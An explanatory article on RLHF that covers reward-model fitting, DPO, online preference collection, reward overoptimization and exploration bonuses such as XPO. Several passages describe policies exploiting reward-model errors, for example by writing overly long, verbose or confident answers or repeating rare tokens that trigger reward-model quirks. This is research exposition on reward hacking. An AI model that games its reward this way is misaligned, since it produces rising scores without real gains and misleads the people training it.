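# Exploring Unusual Responses and the Reliability of Reward Models in RLHF

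## How does RLHF turn comparisons into a trained model, and where does exploration enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as tact or clarity. A chess program can learn from wins and losses. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that text generation has no such built-in reward, so developers have to construct one from data.

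RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training after pretraining on bulk text into three parts: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. Exploration means making attempts whose value is still unknown instead of repeating those that already score well. RLHF complicates this because the score comes from a second model trained on a limited set of human judgments. The second model also scores attempts unlike any in that set, but those scores aren't based on human judgments of similar attempts.

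### From two responses to a score

The developer starts with a model that can already answer questions, usually because of supervised fine-tuning on example answers. A frozen copy serves as the reference model, π_ref, and the copy being trained is the policy, π. The two are identical when training begins. Formally, the policy is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, such as this one from Lambert's book: "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking."

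The developer samples two responses. One briskly tells the user to practice the slides and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. A labeler marks the better one, and the two responses with their label form one comparison.

Preference labels are noisy. Labelers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard, agreed with each other about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To collect more comparisons per prompt, OpenAI had them rank four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

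The developer then fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number r(x, y). It is typically the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

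Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which makes the observed labels as probable as possible.

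The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons can therefore identify relative rewards but not absolute ones. The labels also provide direct evidence only about responses that somebody compared, and the network extrapolates to score the rest. A response's true reward is what the labelers would have said of it, and the reward model's score is an estimate of that.

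### Training the policy on the scores

Now the policy generates responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts probability toward responses with high scores. Developers usually subtract a cost for drifting away from the reference model, the KL penalty, so that the policy maximizes

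E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favors responses that the reference model rarely gives. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

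This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. When β is large, these factors are all close to 1 and the policy stays near the reference model, but as β shrinks, the scores increasingly determine the policy's probabilities.

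To illustrate the sizes involved, suppose the reference model gives an unusual answer a million times less often than its usual one, and the reward model scores the unusual answer one point higher.

| β | Boost to the unusual answer, exp(1/β) | Unusual answer against the usual one, at the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 370,000 times rarer |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 45 times rarer |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 485 times more common |
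| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁵ times more common |

The last row uses the β from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A one-point lead means the reward model predicts that 73% of labels would favor the unusual answer. At the optimum with β = 0.05, that lead is enough to overturn million-to-one odds against the answer. Actual training only approximates the optimum, since it runs for a limited number of steps and can reinforce only responses that the policy samples.

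The boost is the same whether the extra point is real or an error in the reward model. If training keeps finding such errors, the score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. This is called overoptimization, and OpenAI's team added its KL penalty to mitigate it.

### Merging the two steps

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Their starting point is the exact solution above, solved for the reward:

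r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy and the reference model. For a comparison in which the labeler preferred y₁ to y₂, it is

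−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) now serves as the score, so the policy defines an implicit reward. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue.

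The simplification has a drawback for exploration, because DPO in its basic form trains only on labeled responses, whereas a separate reward model can score any number of new ones. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a policy from incoming labels without a reward model. This did somewhat better than RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons but fell well short of their version with a reward model. The result is suggestive rather than decisive, because it depends on one team's tuning of its own methods and the paper deliberately omits the detail needed to reproduce it.

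### When the comparisons arrive

In offline RLHF, the developer collects all comparisons before training the policy, typically using responses from the reference model. The policy may later produce responses very different from these, but the developer does not collect new labels for them.

In iterated RLHF, the developer trains a policy, then repeatedly samples new responses from it, has people label them, and retrains both the reward model and the policy. In the version that Asghari and colleagues tested, each round gathers 25,600 comparisons, in 400 batches of 64, and then trains a new reward model and a new policy from their original starting points on everything collected so far. OpenAI's team also described such a loop for InstructGPT, although most of its comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

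Shorter rounds keep the labels closer to the policy's current behavior, but the repeated retraining takes a lot of compute. Fully online collection avoids restarting training each round. After every batch of 64 comparisons, Asghari and colleagues make a small update to the reward model, then to the policy, and sample the next batch from the updated policy.

Researchers do not use "online" consistently. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) counts RLHF with a fixed reward model as online, because the policy gets feedback on its responses as it produces them, but notes that other researchers call it offline. The disagreement is about whether a fixed reward model can substitute for the people whose preferences it was trained to predict.

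Refreshing the responses can help a great deal even without new human labels. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the reward model fixed and varied only how often they refreshed the model that generates responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a GPT-4 model judges answers to instructions. The win rate was 53% when all the responses came from the starting model, 82% with a refresh every ten updates, and 83% with a refresh at every update. Because the judge was also a language model, the result is only indirect evidence about what people would prefer. From here on, "fully online" means that new labels, not just new responses, arrive throughout training.

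### What makes a response rare

A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Even if every token in a 200-token answer had a 90% chance, the whole answer would have a chance of about one in 1.4 billion. So even the most ordinary long response is improbable in absolute terms.

It is most useful to define a rare response as one much less probable, under the policy or the reference model, than the responses that model typically gives to the same prompt. Longer texts tend to be less probable because their probability is a product of more factors below 1, so it makes sense to compare responses of similar length. Differences in wording also complicate the comparison. Advice to do a practice run tonight has many phrasings, each improbable alone, which together make up a very common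 kind of answer. An odd phrasing of that advice is a rare string, but labeling it would probably teach the reward model little about what else could help a nervous speaker.

It also matters which model the definition refers to, because after enough training, a response that was rare under the reference model can become the policy's standard answer. If all the comparisons came from the reference model, the reward model then repeatedly scores a kind of text that hardly appeared in its training data.

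### Labeled and unlabeled use

Rare responses come up at two points in RLHF. The first is the selection of responses for people to compare. Ordinary online methods rely on the randomness of the policy's own samples to produce rare responses, which *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls passive exploration. Developers can instead steer the selection, for instance with an exploration bonus, a training term that favors responses thought to be underexplored. If a rare response turns out to be bad, the immediate loss is the effort of one label, and that label helps correct the reward model.

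Exploration also enters during policy training, where the reward model scores responses that no person looks at. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage then used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the policy produced about 256,000 responses for the reward model to score. If the reward model scores a rare response too highly, training makes that response more probable, and nothing within that stage corrects the error.

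Fully online training still contains both uses. In each round of the online method of Asghari and colleagues, the policy generates sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts. Two of the sixteen go to a simulated labeler, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro that supplies preferences in place of people. The policy update uses that pair and also the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen, whether or not they were labeled. The policy then generates sixteen responses to each of another 64 prompts, and none of these are labeled. Each round therefore produces 2,048 responses, of which 128 are labeled. Even for labeled pairs, the policy trains on the preference predicted by the reward model being trained, so the labels affect the policy only through that model.

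In the example of the panicking speaker, the policy might very rarely suggest opening the talk by admitting to being nervous. That might be better advice than another practice run, or it might be terrible, and comparisons between the usual answers will not settle which. If the response reaches labelers, they can judge it and the reward model can learn from their judgments. If it appears only during policy training, its score depends on how the reward model extrapolates. A score that is too low discourages a good answer, while one that is too high can teach the policy to give this advice to every nervous speaker, and the rising score will look like progress. The answer's rarity makes its score risky to train on and is also a reason to show it to a labeler.

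## Why would a reward model misjudge responses the policy rarely produces?

A reward model misjudges rare responses mainly because the comparisons it was trained on included nothing like them. Training the policy then makes the problem worse because it favors the responses that score highest, whether they are good or just overrated.

### Scores far from the comparisons

Suppose every comparison for the panicking speaker involves answers of 50 to 150 words, and labelers tend to choose the longer one because it contains more useful advice. A reward model that gives more points for more words will fit these labels well, and so will one that adds points up to 200 words and subtracts them after that. The two models give the same scores to every answer in the data but very different scores to a 600-word answer. Nothing in the labels shows which is right, so the longer answer's score depends on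 which pattern the network happened to learn. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length as an example of this failure, and mention having seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would be better.

A reward model makes extrapolation errors when it misjudges responses unlike those in its training comparisons. A routine accuracy test can miss these errors because its held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses.

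Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured something close to this gap. They used a large reward model in place of the labelers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then paired the responses that a policy produced during reinforcement learning with the starting model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the small reward model ranked each pair as the large one did. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the responses contained only tokens that the comparison data supported at that point in the text. Agreement fell to 58.10% when the responses contained unsupported tokens; guessing would give 50%. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew as training went on.

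The drop is large, but extrapolation may not explain all of it. Unsupported responses came disproportionately from late in training, when the policy had already learned to produce high-scoring text. The policy probably produced some of them because the reward model overrated them.

Reward models can also lose accuracy when the preferences change, not just the responses. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained strong models on preference labels from weaker ones. The resulting reward models could appear successful on familiar data but fail to transfer to other preference datasets. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences about style, tested 24 reward models. The best accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% when the model had to pick the right response from a larger set. Picking from a set is harder because the model errs if it scores even one alternative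 above the right response.

### How choosing high scores selects errors

If a prompt has n equally good responses, and the reward model's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then the model is right on average. But the response it scores highest is the one with the largest upward error, which averages roughly σ√(2 ln n) for large n.

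Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It uses the reward model without training the policy. Its KL divergence from the policy is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, where log is the natural logarithm.

| Responses sampled | Average error of the top-scoring one | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.0σ | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8σ | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.6 |
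| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 8.2 |

Reinforcement learning doesn't literally sort a list, but it raises the probability of responses that score above the alternatives, so it selects errors too.

Real responses also differ in quality. Suppose true rewards are normal as well, with the same standard deviation as the errors. The best-scoring of sixteen responses then leads the average by about 2.5σ, of which half is real and half is error. In general, the real share of the lead is

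Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)]

This is the simplest form of what Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In this simple case, the chosen response's true reward is lower than its score, but selecting more strongly for high scores still raises the true reward.

Selecting the response with the highest predicted reward can lower the true reward if the reward model's errors are larger for some responses than for others, as we would expect when it extrapolates. Suppose 990 of 1,000 responses are ordinary and equally good, with errors of standard deviation 0.3. The other ten are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 3, and each is one point worse than the ordinary ones. The largest overestimate is about 1 point among the ordinary responses and about 4.6 points among the unfamiliar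 ones. An unfamiliar response therefore gets the highest score about 95% of the time, so selecting by score does worse on average than choosing at random.

The reward model can also underrate a good unusual answer. This mistake is harder to notice because training then makes the answer even rarer.

### Rare, unfamiliar and wrongly scored

A response can be improbable under the reference model, far from the reward model's training data, or scored incorrectly. Each of these can be true without the other two, but discussions of overoptimization often conflate them.

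A reward model can accurately judge a response that the policy rarely produces. If a developer collects comparisons of answers written by professional speech coaches, the reward model may judge such answers well, even though the reference model would almost never write one. Dai and colleagues found that distance from the starting model was a poor guide to where their reward models were reliable. Their method discourages tokens that the comparison data does not support and constrains the policy less within the supported region. With this method, the true reward kept rising at KL distances where runs with an ordinary KL penalty had already overoptimized.

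A response can also be ordinary for the reference model and unlike anything in the comparisons, yet still be scored correctly. Suppose all the comparisons are in English and the policy answers a Portuguese question in its usual way. A reward model built on a multilingual language model may well rank the answer correctly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a related result. It trained a small language model against a judge's estimate of whether each answer was correct. The judge had been calibrated without any of that policy's answers, but over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. So a reward doesn't always become unreliable as the policy changes. However, the questions had an answer key, which makes them an easier case than tact or clarity, and the policy's answers may have resembled those used for calibration.

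Finally, a reward model can give an ordinary response the wrong score. The reward models of Dai and colleagues misranked about a quarter of the pairs even on responses that the comparison data supported. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and such answers are not rare. Its other example, repeating rare tokens that trigger quirks of the reward model's training, probably combines all three properties.

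*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained a policy to search for reward-model errors, using disagreement between two reward models as a sign of unfamiliar text. But two models may both rate a response highly and differ only on how highly, so the search also required a very low score from the second model. This made it more likely that the response was actually bad.

### The experiment that measured overoptimization

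Finding where the true reward peaks requires measuring it repeatedly during training, which would take an enormous number of human labels. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

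The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The researchers described the gold score with simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as log n, so simple selection would produce a score gain proportional to d. The b term pulls the curve back down. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

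Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula has an obvious flaw near the start of training, where its slope is infinite, and the researchers say it probably doesn't hold there.

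They attribute the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score to ordinary selection of noise, and the downward pull of b mostly to the reward model's failure on unfamiliar responses, which they call extremal Goodhart. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not measure errors on individual responses, but it fits the arithmetic above, since equal normal errors can't make the true reward fall.

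Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, *a* stayed nearly constant as reward model size increased, while *b* shrank, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training a reward model on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as much data raised it substantially.

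A larger policy, by contrast, did not overoptimize more. The team optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger one started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization across methods. Plotting gold score against proxy score made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

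Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the policy achieved a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as early stopping would have. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

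A bigger limitation of the design is that the gold model and the proxies are similar networks from one family, so they may share blind spots that people don't have. The experiment also uses the gold score as the truth, which leaves out cases where labelers choose a response that only appears to be what they wanted.

### What later work has revised

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The formula Gao and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning fit these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, which they had used for best-of-n, fit about equally well. The rise and fall of the true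 reward looks robust, but the choice between the two formulas looks less certain than it did in 2022.

The original experiment also left open how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence.

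The argument starts with a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within K nats of one that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). The comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data gives no reason to expect any other response to be better or worse than average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best compared response that suits the prompt. If a fraction p of responses suit a given prompt, the expected gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

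The lower of the two ceilings applies. Once the drift K exceeds roughly log(pM), further drift can't increase true reward and risks overoptimization. Because this ceiling is logarithmic, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by only about 2.3 nats.

A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%, so gains clearly diminish as M grows. The square root is much less certain, because plain log M explained 99.0% and did slightly better in the smallest model's runs with noisy labels. The experiments reranked or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

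Two of the theory's assumptions matter for exploration. The first is that rewards are independent, so labeling some responses gives no information about the others. Real reward models do generalize, though sometimes badly. The second is that the developer chooses which responses to compare without any information about their rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, in which earlier labels guide later comparisons, to future work.

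### Unlimited data from the wrong distribution

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons from the starting model, however many there are, may not make the reward model accurate on all responses.

A reward model has a limited number of parameters and generally can't represent human judgment exactly. Training therefore finds a compromise that is most accurate where comparisons are plentiful. With unlimited data from the reference model, it finds the best possible compromise for the reference model's responses. Call its parameters θ°. The policy has since moved, and a different compromise, θ*, would be best for the responses it now gives. If L_π is the expected loss on pairs from the current policy, then

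L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ*)

The two sides are equal when the policy hasn't moved from the reference model, but they generally differ otherwise, and more data from the reference model doesn't remove the difference. The policy then trains on the wrong compromise and may miss the best achievable behavior however long it trains.

The argument depends on the reward model being unable to match human judgment exactly. If some setting of its parameters did match, training on unlimited data would in principle find it, because a language model gives every response some probability. But a response with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in a billion samples, so with any realistic dataset the reward model would still have to extrapolate to it.

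Collecting new labels as the policy changes would address the mismatch directly, but at a cost. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likelier to produce. The weight on a pair is

w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π_ref(y₁|x) · π_ref(y₂|x)]

If both responses are now ten times as probable as before, the pair counts 100 times as much. With exact weights, the average loss over the old data equals, in expectation, the loss on the current policy's pairs. The researchers tried this on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model. Standard training stopped improving, while three rounds of reweighting and retraining came close to the optimum.

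Text is harder because the weights can become very large. Suppose the policy makes each token of a 106-token response 5% more probable. The whole response becomes about 176 times as probable, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 31,000. A few comparisons can then dominate training. The paper's bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a tenfold larger weight requires about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

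To limit large weights, Ackermann and colleagues raise each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 31,000 into 1.01. They also replace the denominator with a mixture of the old and new distributions, which caps the weight at 10 before it is raised to that power and at about 1.002 afterward. In their language experiments, no comparison therefore gets much more weight than it would in ordinary training. The weights can still fall below 1 for responses that the policy rarely produces now, but a pair has to become about 10⁴⁶ times less probable to lose a tenth of its weight.

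The method still performed well. Judged by a gold model instead of people, a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts beat the dataset's summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO, averaged over three runs. On a chatbot task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 69.5% in a single run. The extra reward-model training lengthened a typical run from 549 to 653 minutes.

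How much of this comes from the weights is doubtful. The method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original reference model, and the researchers tested that change separately, in single runs on the summarization task:

| Training method | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
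| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the total improvement and does not change the reward model. Retraining may add some improvement whatever the weights, simply by replacing the particular errors that the policy had begun to exploit. The theoretical point still holds, and the toy problem illustrates it well, but the language results are weak evidence that importance weighting corrects a reward model's judgment of long texts.

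Reweighting also can't help with responses that appear in no comparisons, such as the suggestion to open the talk by admitting nervousness.

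## Why steer comparisons toward rare responses, and how is it done?

Ordinary online RLHF leaves it to chance whether a rare response ever reaches a labeler. Xie and colleagues argue that chance isn't good enough.

Xie and colleagues start from the observation that checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one. Labelers could therefore recognize answers better than any they could write themselves, and a model that kept proposing new answers and learning from their judgments might eventually surpass them. The obstacle is the number of labels this would take. If a policy samples only its usual answers, most of the labels go toward distinguishing those answers from each other, and the policy is unlikely to produce a new and correct proof by chance. Xie and colleagues therefore want training to push the policy toward responses it has not tried, which they call deliberate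 exploration.

### How long luck can take

A tiny example makes the argument precise. A prompt has two possible responses, with true rewards of 1 and 0.5, so under the Bradley-Terry formula a labeler prefers the better one 62% of the time. The reference model gives the better response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). Training uses online DPO. In each round, the current policy produces two responses, a labeler compares them, and DPO refits the policy to all comparisons so far.

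In most rounds both samples are the common response, which happens with probability (1 − ε)², or about 1 − 2ε. Comparing a response with itself provides no information. The DPO loss for that pair is log 2 whatever the policy is, so refitting can leave the policy unchanged. The chance of going T rounds without seeing the better response is therefore about (1 − 2ε)^T, which is still about 37% when T = 1/(2ε). Substituting for ε shows that online DPO can fail for up to ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds (Proposition 2.1), where failing means that every policy so far scores at least 1/8 below the best possible value of the KL-penalized objective.

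| β | How often the reference model gives the better response | Rounds for which online DPO can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

Online DPO doesn't find the better response because no comparison has included it, not because of the KL penalty. Switching to that response entirely would add a penalty of β·log(1/ε) = 1/8 but raise the reward by about 1/2. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy would give the better response about 2 × 10¹⁶ times as often as the common one.

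This is a worst case. Xie and colleagues state the proposition only for β below about 0.087, and the β values in the table are meaningful only relative to the differences in reward. If every reward were twice as large, a β of 0.02 would behave like 0.01. The delay comes from the rarity of the responses, and β matters because a smaller β makes even rarer responses worth switching to.

The two responses in the example also have nothing in common, so labels on one can't affect the other. In a language model, each update changes the probability of many responses that nobody has labeled. If labelers keep preferring warm, candid advice for the panicking speaker from the first section, the policy might become more likely to suggest admitting to nerves long before anyone compares such an answer. So the proposition proves that passive exploration can fail badly, but not how often it does for real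 models.

### What XPO adds to DPO

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) changes online DPO in two places. It draws one response of each pair from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference model. It then refits the policy by minimizing

α Σ log π(ỹ|x) + (DPO loss on all comparisons so far)

The first term is the exploration bonus, with a weight α that the developer chooses. Minimizing log π(ỹ|x) makes ỹ less probable. Since ỹ is sampled from the reference model, the bonus mostly lowers the probability of that model's typical responses. The second term makes the policy's implicit rewards agree with the labels.

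Xie and colleagues interpret this as optimism, the principle of acting on the most favorable view of the world that the data allow. If the view is right, the policy earns a high reward, and if it's wrong, the policy at least gets informative labels. To see the connection, rearrange DPO's formula for the reward:

β log Z(x) = r(x, ỹ) − β log(π(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x))

The left side is the best value of the objective that any policy could reach on this prompt. For a given reward r(x, ỹ), lowering π(ỹ|x) raises the right side. A policy that gives the usual answers less often therefore acts as if the prompt had an answer better than those.

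In the two-response example, XPO's bonus works after one round. Xie and colleagues let training choose between two policies, the reference model and the optimal policy. After a comparison of the common response with itself, both have the same DPO loss, and the proof of Proposition 2.1 resolves the tie in favor of the reference model. XPO's bonus makes training choose the optimal policy instead, because the log-probability of the common response is about −37.5 under that policy at β = 0.01 and almost 0 under the reference model. The better response then appears in the comparisons, and labelers can start to confirm that it is better.

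But the bonus would have the same effect if the untried response were worse and one of the available policies favored it. It specifies only which responses should lose probability, not which should gain it. With two responses, any probability one loses must go to the other. In a language model, it could go to a good unusual answer, a longer version of the usual one, or nonsense, depending on how the network generalizes. The DPO term restrains the policy only to the extent that existing labels bear on the new responses. Otherwise, the correction has to come from the next round of labels.

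XPO also has a guarantee on how many comparisons it needs. The number grows with what Xie and colleagues call coverability, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover everything the candidate policies might do. In the example, a fair coin covers both responses to within a factor of 2. Earlier guarantees for passive methods depended on how well the reference model covers them, and at β = 0.01 that model underrepresents the better response by a factor of about 268,000.

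The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. When rewards span five points, that factor alone multiplies the number of comparisons by about 485 million.

### A first test of XPO

Xie and colleagues tried XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a preference model supplying the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, the final model scored 29.35, compared with 27.33 for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, it scored 27.2 against 24.9. They warn that win rates can vary by three to four points between training runs that differ only in random seed, which is more than either difference here.

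A cruder way of exploring did at least as well on AlpacaEval 2. An earlier model from the same starting point was trained by comparing the best-scoring and worst-scoring of eight responses it generated to each prompt. It scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 but only 23.1 on Arena-Hard, and it used four times as many generated responses.

The experiment also departed from the theory. β was 0.1, just outside the range of Proposition 2.1, although the rewards were on a different scale. Both responses came from the current policy, which the paper warns can prevent adequate exploration when β is small. The weight of the bonus was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. So the test shows that a slight push away from sampled responses is compatible with good results, but not that XPO overcomes the problem described in the proposition.

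### Why the textbook bonus cancels out

Shortly before XPO, other researchers had proposed two similar methods, SELM (Self-Exploring Language Models) and VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization). Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, trace these methods to a common idea. Many reward models fit the labels about equally well. Among them, choose one under which the best policy would do very well, so that the policy goes looking for those high rewards. Formally, the reward model minimizes

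(Bradley-Terry loss) − κ · max over π of {E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)}

where κ is the weight of the bonus.

However, this bonus has no effect on the policy. The maximum inside it equals β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. DPO substitutes β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the reward, so each term of the sum becomes π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = π(y|x). These probabilities sum to one, so the bonus is β log 1 = 0 for every policy.

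A reward model can get this bonus just by adding ten points to every score, which raises the maximum by ten but leaves the policy unchanged.

SELM avoids the problem by subtracting the average reward of the reference model's responses, so adding ten points to every response's reward does not increase the bonus. The bonus then reduces to −β times the average of log π(ỹ|x) over reference responses, which is XPO's term, plus a constant. The sum equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), a KL divergence with the two models in the opposite order from the usual penalty. SELM and XPO therefore directly reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

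VPO subtracts the average reward under a separate "calibration" distribution. In practice, it uses rejected responses in place of that distribution, but Li and colleagues point out that these responses don't satisfy the property that VPO's derivation requires of it.

The cancellation is therefore a flaw in the general recipe, not in the losses these methods minimize in practice, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the fixes work only for the usual penalty, reverse KL, or KL(π ‖ π_ref). With other measures of distance, such as forward KL, the unmodified bonus doesn't cancel. Instead, it discourages exploration by pulling the policy back toward the reference model.

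### A condition for optimism, and the repair

Li and colleagues then state what a bonus has to do to count as optimistic:

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [∂(bonus)/∂π(y|x)] < 0

Here π_s is the mixture of all the policies that have produced comparisons so far. The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes a response's probability up, or down if it is negative. The condition requires this derivative to be lower the more often past policies gave the response. Each response contributes −π_ref(y|x)·log π(y|x) to the SELM and XPO bonus, which has derivative −π_ref/π. This is more negative for responses that are common under the reference model, so the condition holds when the reference model is used in place of π_s.

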